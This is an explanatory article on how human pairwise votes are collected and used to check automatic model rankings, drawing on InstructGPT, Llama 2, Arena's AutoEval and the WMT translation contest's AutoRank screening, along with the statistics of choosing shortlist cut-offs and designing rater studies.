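# Human pairwise comparison in alignment evaluation, and how it is used to check automatic rankings

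## What human pairwise comparison is and why automatic rankings are checked against it

In human pairwise comparison, a person reads two language models' responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers use these comparisons to find out which model people prefer and to check the cheaper rankings that software produces automatically.

One prompt from OpenAI's early work is a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only to continue text, answered that the ball would bounce off because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback, answered that nobody could predict the outcome accurately, listed factors such as the weight of the ball, and then gave some likely results, including that the pumpkin would be obliterated. A person comparing the two answers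 will almost certainly pick InstructGPT's, and that choice counts as one vote.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, printed this pair as an example of InstructGPT's mistakes. They noted that the pumpkin would probably explode and that the model hedged when it could have answered plainly. The response likely to win the vote is therefore one that the model's developers considered poor.

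Alignment evaluation here means checking whether a model does what people want helpfully, truthfully and without causing harm. Ouyang and colleagues started from similar criteria (helpful, honest, harmless) but had trouble measuring some of them. To measure honesty, they would have had to compare the model's statements with its beliefs, which they had no way to inspect, so they measured truthfulness instead. They first asked their labellers, the contractors who compared the responses, whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because labellers had to guess how someone would use the text. For helpfulness they relied on the labellers' preferences, which became the study's main metric.

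A program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but there is no key for a request like "write a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach", because countless stories would do. Much of what people ask of language models is similarly open-ended. In OpenAI's data, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, which automatic metrics handle well, made up about 18%. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks, labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's public announcement of InstructGPT, says the company used human preferences because the problems are subjective and simple automatic metrics do not fully capture them.

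### Why people compare and do not grade

Pairwise comparison does not require raters to share a scale. If a developer instead asked for marks out of seven, raters would use the marks differently. One might give a five to a response that another would give a six, so the average would mix the quality of the responses with the generosity of the raters. A harsh rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two responses is better, even if they would give each response different marks.

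Voters' standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models and can also declare both responses bad. They kept only votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with a mean share of 17.1%. But relative verdicts were stable in 2024, when the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13).

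Chen and colleagues model a vote using $q_a$ and $q_b$, the quality of the two responses as the voter perceives it, and $r$, the minimum quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both responses when $\max(q_a, q_b) < r$, and otherwise prefers the one with the higher $q$. Raising $r$ makes rejections more common but does not change which response has the higher $q$. It can still shift the overall preference between two models, because the comparisons that become rejections could have favoured one of them. Chen and colleagues found a stable preference in the votes, but the formula does not guarantee it.

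The same drift appeared within individual voters, at 1.90 points a month. However, the log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. The log also contains no prompt text, and the controls for harder prompts rely partly on tags that a language model assigned. Neither problem affects the contrast between the two kinds of verdict. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model of August 2024 would score about 78% against an average model of May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all of Arena was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so that share alone would not have shown the improvement.

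Developers also have other reasons for using comparisons. In *Llama 2* (2023), a report on a family of chat models, Meta says it chose comparisons for its training data mainly because they let it collect more varied prompts. Lambert (2026) adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

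A pairwise comparison doesn't show whether either response is good. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often only better than the alternatives, and that all of them may be wrong. For example, Meta's labellers also marked each response as safe or unsafe, and in 35% of the safety comparisons both responses were unsafe, which the labellers' choices alone would not have shown.

### Automatic rankings and what they rest on

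Human votes are slow and costly to collect. Ten candidate models form 45 pairs, so collecting one vote per pair on each of 1,000 prompts takes 45,000 votes. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000. Such contracts buy training data, but the raters do the same kind of work. To avoid this expense, developers use automatic rankings, which order models without new human votes, usually based on the output of a reward model or an AI judge.

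A reward model learns from past human comparisons to give a single response a number that predicts human preference. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs to minimise, on average over their comparisons,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other response, $r$ the reward model's score (no longer Chen and colleagues' threshold), and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores is then the predicted log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other, the same form as the Bradley–Terry model that converts votes into ranks. Only the difference matters. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, and Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores until responses written by their labellers averaged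 zero. A high reward therefore carries no more of an absolute verdict than the votes behind it.

An AI judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to compare two responses or to grade one. Meta, for example, asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers, A and B. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes such judges as a scalable way to approximate human preferences, which are otherwise very expensive to obtain.

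Reward models became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers take a model that can already follow instructions, train a reward model on human comparisons, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. People also use "RLHF" loosely for related methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. RLHF complicates evaluation because the score used to rank the candidates may be the same score they were trained to increase.

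Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a large public source of human votes. University researchers launched it in the spring of 2023, and visitors bring their own prompts. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported over 240,000 votes, and about a year later *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total above 3 million. Researchers who build AI judges commonly test them against Arena's ranking. For instance, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Arena's ratings as the ground truth to measure how well automatic rankings work.

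### InstructGPT and Llama 2

The main result of the InstructGPT study was a measure of human preference. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who had done well on a screening test. They judged responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. For each model, the researchers calculated a win rate, the share of comparisons it won against another model. The largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points), and 71% of the time (plus or minus 4) when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. The contractors even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

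OpenAI used reward-model scores on a validation set to pick the final version of the model it had trained on written demonstrations, but it relied on people's votes for evidence that the whole method had worked. When collecting the training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, whereas in the final evaluation it asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. This change of instructions could explain part of any gap between the reward model's scores and the final votes.

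InstructGPT might have simply learned the tastes of the forty people who labelled its training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with a separate group of labellers who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers, which only partly answers the concern because both groups came from the same vendors.

Meta's team trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat, with several variants at each round. To save money and time, it chose among the variants using scores from its latest reward models. Human raters validated only the major versions.

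To test whether the scores could be used this way, the team asked three annotators to grade responses to helpfulness and safety prompts on a seven-point scale, then plotted the average reward against the grades. The team judged the reward models well calibrated overall. This supports using a reward as a rough measure of a response's quality. It is weaker support for using rewards to pick the best of several similar model variants, because the team checked the scores on single responses rather than whole models.

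Meta also found that its helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers less often when they saw little difference between the two responses. The model picked the same response as the labeller 80.7% of the time when the labeller had called one "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the labeller had found the difference negligible or was unsure. These figures measure pair-level agreement, which is how often an automatic evaluator picks the same response as a person. System-level agreement is how closely an automatic ranking of whole models matches the human ranking, and it can be higher because some errors cancel out over many prompts. Meta's calibration check did not measure system-level agreement.

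The team also worried about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. To guard against this, the team tracked a second, more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no divergence from human preferences.

Comparisons of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT gave different results depending on the judge. Meta's reward models scored Llama 2-Chat higher on both helpfulness and safety after the third RLHF version. The team suspected these models were biased towards Llama 2-Chat, so it also used GPT-4 as a judge. This gave a smaller lead, though the latest version still won more than 60%. Three people then judged each pair of responses to about 4,000 prompts. The largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of these comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, a win rate of about 52% with ties counted as half. The automatic and human tests used different prompts, so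 the 60% and 52% figures are only roughly comparable. The human votes put Llama 2-Chat about level with ChatGPT, and the team claimed no more than that.

### Two senses of "gold standard"

The Llama 2 report calls human evaluation a gold standard but also describes it as "inherently subjective and noisy". Both descriptions can be right, because a gold standard can be either a reference for calibrating other measures or a measure that is true, so that whatever it ranks first really is best. The report also uses the phrase in the first sense for responses chosen by a reward model. In one training method, the highest-scoring of several sampled responses to a prompt became "the new gold standard" for the next round, serving as a reference for training even if it had faults.

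Checking an automatic ranking requires only a reference to compare it with. A reward model predicts what people will choose, so their choices show whether it was right, even when they choose badly. If raters are misled by a confident tone, a reward model that favours confident responses has predicted their choices correctly, and the votes will rightly confirm that its ranking reflects what people prefer.

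Human votes must be reasonably repeatable to be a usable reference. Chiang and colleagues reported that Arena's crowd votes agree well with those of expert raters, which is some evidence that the votes are repeatable. It is much weaker evidence that the votes pick the better response, since experts and crowds may share the same tastes. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each vote measures a response's true quality.

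Meta's team found factual questions that both models had answered correctly, where raters preferred Llama 2-Chat for its style. The team warned that the win rate on such questions does not measure how often either model makes things up, which requires a different test. Ouyang and colleagues ran a truthfulness benchmark and counted invented facts separately. They also did not claim that their labellers were the right source of preferences.

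### The order of the work

A developer first ranks the candidate models automatically and uses that ranking to choose which ones go to human raters, a step called screening. The developer then sets up the prompts, raters and voting form, collects the votes, and interprets them with some knowledge of what raters misjudge or cannot see. A statistical model turns the votes into scores and ranks, and an estimate of its uncertainty shows whether there are enough votes to separate the leading models. The developer can then check whether the human ranking confirms the automatic one and, if it does not, look for the cause.

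## Choosing which models to send to human raters

Screening saves votes because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. With 1,000 prompts and one vote per pair on each prompt, cutting ten candidates to three reduces the total from 45,000 votes to 3,000.

Dropping the best model is a much worse error for a screen than letting a weak one through. No later step can recover the best model, because nobody votes on it, whereas a weak model only wastes some votes before the votes show that it is weak. A screen should therefore be judged mainly on how rarely it loses the best candidate, and secondarily on how many candidates it removes.

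Arena and the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) have documented their automatic rankings well enough to show how this works in practice. WMT runs a yearly contest between translation systems.

### How Arena scores a model before people vote

In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on millions of votes from the site to give a newly released model a provisional score in under an hour. Live voting takes days.

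AutoEval first samples real prompts from live comparisons, along with the responses that voters saw. It then has the new model answer each of those prompts, and this answer replaces one of the two original responses (response B). Next, the reward model scores both responses, and a softmax turns the two scores into a vote:

$$p = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

$r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the existing response and the new model's response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the reward model's training objective. If the new response scores 1.2 and the old one 0.8, then $p$ is about 0.60, and the new model gets 0.60 of a win, which Arena calls a soft vote.

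Soft votes reflect the size of the score difference between two responses, which ordinary votes ignore. Suppose the new model's responses score 0.1 higher than its opponents' on every prompt. The reward model then predicts that people would choose the new model's response only about 52.5% of the time. Soft votes give the new model that win rate, whereas counting each comparison as a full win would give it 100%.

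Finally, Arena combines the new model's soft votes with the existing human votes on other models and calculates an Arena score by its usual method. Only the new model's score depends on the reward model, because human votes still determine the other models' positions. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

Arena reports that its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general language models used as judges, including GPT-5. The comparison favours the reward model because it was trained on votes from the same site. A developer whose users differ from Arena's visitors might see a smaller advantage.

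### How well AutoEval predicts the votes

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released after that date, so the reward model had seen no votes on the models in the test. The AutoEval ranking and the later human ranking had a rank correlation above 0.98, where 1 means identical orders. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points (equivalent to a win rate of about 51.4%), and every time when it exceeded 15.

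These figures come from Arena, which has a commercial interest in them. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had reached $100 million in annualised revenue from an evaluation service it sells to AI developers and other businesses. Arena recommends AutoEval for shortlisting models before a full live evaluation.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs fell into each range. If it covers every pair more than 10 points apart, all the errors must lie between 10 and 15 points, because AutoEval correctly ranked every pair more than 15 points apart. If 80 out of 100 such pairs were more than 15 points apart, nearly ten errors could fall among the other 20, and accuracy there would be little better than chance. If Arena's figure instead covers only the pairs between 10 and 15 points apart, accuracy in that range is above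 90%.

Arena measured the "true" gap with live votes, so it is also an estimate with a margin of error. Arena says models within 5 points of each other are indistinguishable even under live voting, so some of AutoEval's apparent mistakes at small gaps may be errors in the human ranking.

Even a correlation above 0.98 depends heavily on how widely the models are spread. If 40 models were spaced evenly across 200 points, and automatic scores missed the true scores by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected correlation between the two would be about 0.996. With the same error, the expected correlation would be lower for models as close together as Arena's leaders.

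*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the Arena leaderboard by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the overall top ten for 31 August to 6 September 2026. Their scores span 15 points, from Claude Fable 5 at 1507 to Muse Spark 1.1 at 1492. An error of 5 points would reduce the correlation within this group to about 0.72, because the same error is much larger relative to the differences between these models.

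Of the 45 pairs in that top ten, 21 are within 5 points, only 10 are more than 10 points apart, and none is more than 15 apart. AutoEval's strongest results therefore cover few of the comparisons that matter to a developer choosing between leading models. They are more useful further down the table or where models differ more, as on Arena's front-end development leaderboard, where first and tenth place were 172 points apart that week.

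### AutoRank and the translation contest

WMT has a fuller public record of screening because its organisers publish both the automatic ranking and the human grades. In 2025, 36 teams entered the general translation task, and the organisers added 24 more systems, including online translation services and general language models. There were too many submissions for people to evaluate them all, so the organisers used a procedure called AutoRank to choose which systems raters would see (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

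For most language pairs, AutoRank combines five scores. Two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, grade each translation without seeing a human translation. Two trained metrics, MetricX and XCOMET, predict human grades using a professional reference translation. The fifth score comes from CometKiwi, which predicts human grades from only the source text and the translation being graded.

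The five scores use different scales, so the organisers first rescale them. For system $i$ and metric $m$, with $x_i^{(m)}$ the system's average score on the test set, the rescaled score is

$$z_i^{(m)} = \frac{x_i^{(m)} - \operatorname{median}\big(x^{(m)}\big)}{Q_{100}^{(m)} - Q_{25}^{(m)}}$$

where $Q_{100}$ is the best score any system achieved on that metric and $Q_{25}$ is the 25th percentile. (A tiny minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero.) The simpler method of placing the worst system at 0 and the best at 1 has a drawback. One disastrous system would stretch the scale and squeeze the good systems together near the top. Measuring from the median and ignoring the bottom quarter when setting the scale reduces that effect without removing any system.

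AutoRank then averages a system's rescaled scores with equal weights and maps the averages $\bar z_i$ onto a line from 1 to $N$, the number of systems:

$$\text{AutoRank}_i = 1 + (N-1)\,\frac{\bar z_{\max} - \bar z_i}{\bar z_{\max} - \bar z_{\min}}$$

The best system gets 1 and the worst gets $N$, and the scores preserve the distances between systems. In English to Czech, for example, the top system scored 1.0 and the second 3.4, a clear lead that ranks of 1 and 2 would not show.

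Organisers first selected the eight highest-placed constrained systems, meaning those with openly released weights and no more than 20 billion parameters. They then added the highest-placed remaining systems, constrained or not, until they had 18, or occasionally more. Systems that were not selected kept their automatic rank as their official result.

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published the automatic order in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* before the human grades were ready. They warned that some teams had optimised their systems for the metrics in AutoRank. A team can do this during training, by rewarding translations that a metric scores highly, or afterwards, by generating several translations and keeping the one with the best score. Either method can improve a system's AutoRank without an equal gain in quality. The organisers combined several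 metrics to limit the problem, but noted that scores from trained metrics tend to agree and that teams may have optimised for AI judges too.

### How the human grades reordered the shortlist

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated. In the human evaluation, it came first among the machine systems only in English to Korean, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general language model, did best overall and finished in the top group in 14 pairs.

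Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training may explain the difference. Its developers used reinforcement learning, with a larger version of XCOMET and an AI judge providing the training signal. Both are closely related to AutoRank's components. *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Zheng, 2025) describes rewards intended to improve alignment with both human preferences and evaluation metrics.

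Despite the tuning, human raters placed Shy-hunyuan-MT among the five best machine systems they graded in 13 of the 16 language pairs, and it was still the strongest constrained system overall. AutoRank therefore usually worked for shortlisting systems, but it was much less reliable for identifying the best one. Its top-ranked system was the raters' best machine system in only two pairs, English to Korean and English to Bhojpuri.

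A developer who had sent only AutoRank's top three systems to raters would have missed the highest-graded system in four of the 16 language pairs. In two of those pairs, AutoRank had placed that system fourth. The clearest failure was English to Egyptian Arabic.

| System | Place in AutoRank | GPT-4.1's grade as judge | Human grade (0–100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
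| Wenyiil | 2 | 73.3 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 3 | 73.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 11 | 75.7 | 56.8 |
| Claude 4 | 13 | 80.0 | 55.7 |
| Command A | 15 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

Raters gave AutoRank's top three systems very low scores and preferred the system it ranked tenth. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic when the task asked for Egyptian Arabic, and that metrics that don't take the target language's name as input would probably miss this error. The AI judges' prompt did name the language.

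The better systems fell so far because of how the metrics were averaged. On CometKiwi, Shy-hunyuan-MT had a rescaled score of about 0.80 and Gemini had 0, the median. GPT-4.1 as judge reversed the order, giving Gemini 0.72 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.38. An average of these two metrics would still favour Shy-hunyuan-MT, by 0.59 to 0.36, and it also had the best scores on MetricX and XCOMET. The five systems that GPT-4.1 graded highest were also the five that people graded highest, though in a different order, but the equal-weight average ranked them much lower.

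Looking at each metric separately before choosing candidates for human evaluation is safer than relying on GPT-4.1 alone. In hindsight, using only GPT-4.1 looks like a good choice for WMT on one language pair, but the translations it graded included its own. A candidate that one credible metric places near the top may deserve human evaluation even if its average is mediocre.

Nobody graded the systems below the cut, so we can't tell from WMT's results how often it excluded a winner. The places reserved for constrained systems provided one accidental test. IRB-MT ranked 22nd in the automatic order for Egyptian Arabic, too low for a list of the top 18, but was included as one of the eight best constrained systems. Human raters placed it sixth among the machine systems, with a grade of 51.9. They never saw some of the systems just above it in AutoRank, and one of those might have done equally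 well.

Raters in the 2025 human evaluation graded translations rather than comparing them in pairs. In 14 language pairs, they marked each error as minor or major and then gave the translation a score from 0 to 100. In the other two, they marked and classified the errors, and a formula calculated the score. The results therefore show how well AutoRank predicted human grades. Pairwise votes could have produced a somewhat different order, but they would be unlikely to place a system that scored 3.2 above one that scored 77.0.

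### Where to make the cut

A developer can choose a cut-off by working out how often errors in the automatic scores would reverse the order of two models. Suppose each automatic score equals the model's true Arena score plus a random error, independent for each model, with a standard deviation of $\tau$ points. The difference between two scores then has an error of $\tau\sqrt{2}$, because both scores contribute. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the models are truly $\Delta$ points apart, the chance that the weaker one scores higher is

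$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\tau\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\tau = 5$, the error of the difference is about 7.1 points, and the chances are:

| True gap (points) | Chance of reversal |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 39% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 15 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 0.2% |

An error of 5 points is an assumption, but it fits reasonably well with AutoEval's reported accuracy of over 90% above 10 points. A developer with past launches can estimate $\tau$ directly by comparing the automatic scores from those launches with the human scores that followed. Part of the difference comes from error in the human scores. If the differences have a standard deviation of 5.6 points and the human scores have a standard error of 2.5, the automatic error $\tau$ is $\sqrt{5.6^2 - 2.5^2}$, or about 5.

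The next step is to keep every model within $c$ points of the highest automatic score. Start with two models. The screen drops the better one only if its rival's automatic score is more than $c$ points higher. This is most likely when the two are almost equal in truth, so setting the chance at 5% in that worst case gives

$$c = 1.645 \times \tau\sqrt{2} \approx 11.6 \text{ points}$$

With more candidates, it is more likely that a weaker model will outscore the best one by chance. For ten candidates, dividing the 5% risk equally among the best model's nine rivals leaves about 0.56% for each, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to about 2.54 and the cut-off to about 18 points. This cut-off is slightly cautious, because adding the nine risks counts some failures more than once.

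In Arena's table from early September, an 18-point band starting at 1507 reaches down to 1489, the twelfth-place model's score, so the whole top ten would go to human raters. If automatic scores have an error of about 5 points, they are accurate enough to separate this group from models much further down, but not to choose safely among its members. On the front-end leaderboard, where first place was 35 points ahead of second, the same band would include only the leader. However, Arena's announcement doesn't report AutoEval's error on that leaderboard, so the right band might be wider.

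A developer may not mind losing a model that is only slightly better than the one it keeps. If only a true lead of at least $\delta$ points matters, the cut-off can shrink by $\delta$, because chance error would have to cancel that lead as well as produce the observed gap. Ignoring leads below 5 points reduces the cut-off for ten candidates from 18 points to 13. The automatic scores don't determine $\delta$, so the developer has to decide how large a gain in quality would justify collecting more votes.

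A fixed "top three" doesn't account for any of this. If we treat the published scores of Arena's top ten as their true strengths and add a random error of 5 points to each, Claude Fable 5, the true leader in this example, falls outside the automatic top three about 19% of the time. In those cases, human raters would never see the best model. Under the 18-point rule, the chance of dropping it is less than 0.5%, but the developer has to send most of the candidates to raters.

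The calculation assumes that errors are random and independent, but the WMT results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Shy-hunyuan-MT led AutoRank in almost every language pair, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If training against a metric adds 20 points to one candidate's automatic score, the band would have to be 20 points wider to give the other candidates the same protection. Running the metric on more prompts reduces the random error but not this bias.

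A developer is therefore better off screening with a scorer that none of the candidates trained on. Where that isn't possible, the developer can rank candidates tuned on the scorer separately from the others and send the best of each group to raters, much as WMT reserved places for constrained systems. Sending one or two randomly chosen rejected models as well can help check what the screen is missing. AutoEval may need the same precautions in future. Arena tested it on models released before its announcement, and developers now have more reason to train towards its scores.

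### Letting people do the screening

For 2026, WMT decided to stop using automatic metrics to choose which systems people evaluate. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would evaluate all systems. Under its rules, WMT (2026) could still remove obviously broken systems, and it could drop the worst unconstrained ones if there were extremely many entries. It also decided not to release a preliminary automatic ranking.

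An evaluation can include every system without collecting the same number of ratings for each. WMT planned to sample weaker systems less and less as the evaluation went on, a method it calls dynamic sampling. *Pearmut* (2026), the paper on the contest's annotation tool, describes one way to do this, an option called epsilon-greedy sampling that gives priority to the best-performing models. In its usual form, the procedure picks the current leaders most of the time but, with a small probability $\epsilon$, picks a system at random. Without the random picks, a good system that got poor grades on its first few translations might never be sampled again.

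This approach still screens the candidates, but it uses human grades to decide which ones to pursue. Tuning a system to XCOMET doesn't help it unless people also like its translations. However, raters have to spend some time on every candidate, including the hopeless ones, and the organisers need software that can update assignments during the work. A company comparing 200 versions of a model may still need an automatic first cut.

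WMT also planned a contrastive evaluation, in which raters see competing translations together. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes such a protocol for several translations. This is closer to pairwise comparison because raters can compare the translations directly, but they still mark errors and grade each translation.

The organisers have released the 2026 human data. *In the Blind* (2026), a study that uses it, counts 102,060 annotation items across 23 campaigns and 48 systems. The official findings paper is due at the conference on 28–29 October 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme lists it with the phrase "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale" in its title.

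*North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, reports that XCOMET and MetricX no longer track human evaluation well and that strong general language models do better as judges. Cohere saw the same pattern in its internal tests and used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge its system on the 2026 test set. If that finding holds, replacing AutoRank's older metrics with stronger judges could improve the shortlist. It would also give developers a new score to train against, so a good result from one year's screen would need checking again the next.

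## Setting up prompts, raters and the voting form

Once screening has produced a shortlist, the developer has to decide which prompts the models will answer, who will judge the responses and which questions to put on the voting form. Each choice can change the result even if the models stay the same. These choices differ widely among Arena, Scale AI's Showdown and OpenAI's GDPval.

### Three designs in use

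On Arena, visitors compare two anonymous models on prompts of their own. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names straight after the vote, and only votes cast before the visitor sees the names count towards the rankings. The site then draws a new pair, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes Showdown, which runs inside a chat application that the data-labelling company provides to its contributors. Users chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison, which they can skip before any response appears. If they accept, they see two unlabelled responses to their latest message, one from their current model and one from another model. The conversation then continues from the winning response.

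*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on office work from 44 occupations. Professionals turned real pieces of their own work into tasks, with reference files such as spreadsheets and drawings. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's finished work with a human professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

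| | Arena | Showdown | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Visitors' own | Users' own, during a conversation | 220 fixed tasks in the public set |
| Model's opponent | Another model | Another model | A human expert |
| Raters | Any visitor | Verified Scale contributors | Experts in the occupation |
| Verdicts | A, B, tie, both bad | Left, right, both good, both bad | Better, worse or as good |

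Arena has since moved partway towards Showdown's design. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting those votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena's scores from before and after the change are therefore based on somewhat different mixes of prompts.

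### Choosing the prompts

A fixed set gives every model the same prompts, so none gets easier ones by luck, and later models can take the same test. But developers may train on the set once it is public, and the prompts reflect the habits of whoever wrote them. GDPval's prompts, for example, are unusually complete, and experts rated 89% of them well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

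Users' own prompts are closer to real use, but different models answer different questions. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a collection of 128,287 human comparisons, two different pairs of models are almost never compared on the same prompt. With enough votes these differences tend to average out, but the mix of prompts still depends on who uses the site. Most of Showdown's prompts needed no more than a high-school or undergraduate education, and only 4.0% were about reasoning. Coding made up only 12.4%, so a company building a coding assistant would learn little from the overall ranking.

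A developer can also collect votes only on prompts where the models differ. Suppose two models respond so similarly on 700 of 1,000 prompts that raters split evenly, and one model wins 70% of the votes on the other 300. Its overall win rate is 56%. Voting only on the 300 reveals the difference with far fewer votes, but the 70% win rate doesn't describe ordinary use. If the votes are meant to check a reward model, the developer should not use its scores to pick these prompts. Choosing the largest score gaps would leave out closely matched responses, where Meta found its own reward model little better than chance.

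After GPT-5 ranked surprisingly low on Showdown, Scale AI had annotators write prompts specifically to expose differences between GPT-5 and other models (described in its follow-up post, *SEAL Showdown*). GPT-5 still lost to 11 of its 12 opponents, with win rates from 25% to 46%, and beat only o4-mini, at 53%. (The post's text gives 846 comparisons, but the rows of its table add up to 918.) GPT-5's poor results on these prompts make it less likely that Showdown's conversational setting caused its low rank, but we can't tell from them whether the other models would have kept their order.

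New prompts give a fairer comparison than the prompts from the screen, even though the models have already answered those, because the screen favours models that happened to do well on its particular prompts. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and luck makes their average automatic scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top candidate will be about 7.7 points above the average. If its responses to those prompts really were better than usual, raters reading the same responses will prefer them too, so it will also lead in the votes, even though that lead would disappear on new prompts.

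Fresh prompts from the same source avoid this problem. The developer should also run the automatic scorer on the new responses, to compare the scorer with the raters on the same texts.

### Generating the responses

Models don't all come with the same tools, so identical settings may not be fair. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its own user interface to use its file-creation features, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a code interpreter. This compares the models roughly as customers would use them. Giving every model the same tools would better isolate the models' own abilities, but it could handicap a model that works best with its own software.

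A model's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In a Showdown ranking that adjusts for features such as length and formatting, Scale AI placed GPT-5 14th at low reasoning effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. On GDPval, a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets a model's provider choose its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). If a developer tunes the system prompt for only one candidate, the votes partly reflect that tuning.

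A model's responses to the same prompt also vary. One response per prompt is enough when there are many prompts, because the variation averages out over the set. GDPval's tasks are expensive to write, so the researchers collected three responses from each model for every task and had three experts judge each response. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Developers should not submit the best of several responses from a model unless its users will also get the best of several.

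Single-turn tests, in which raters judge the response to one message with no earlier conversation, are simple but can miss problems that appear later. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) extended Showdown to spoken conversations, where over half of the comparisons came after the first turn. Early on, models mostly lost because they misunderstood the audio. From the eleventh turn, the content of the response became the more common reason for losing.

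If each model holds its own multi-turn conversation, the two histories soon diverge and raters are no longer comparing responses to the same context. Giving both models the same history avoids this but can favour a model that writes like the one that produced the earlier responses. Arena found that models had an advantage in its new battles when they came from the same organisation as the earlier responses, and it now corrects for this when it calculates scores.

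### Hiding which model wrote what

Raters who know a model's name may vote based on its reputation. Hiding the name is easy, but a response can still reveal which model wrote it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but did not edit the responses. They warned that experts may still have recognised OpenAI's models by their em dashes and Claude by its first-person phrasing, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

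A developer can search the responses for the names of models and companies, then either edit out the names or drop the comparisons that contain them. Editing changes what the model wrote, while dropping comparisons removes a particular kind of prompt from the sample, such as questions about who made the model. Raters may still recognize a model by its style after either change, and rewriting every response in a neutral style would remove something users care about.

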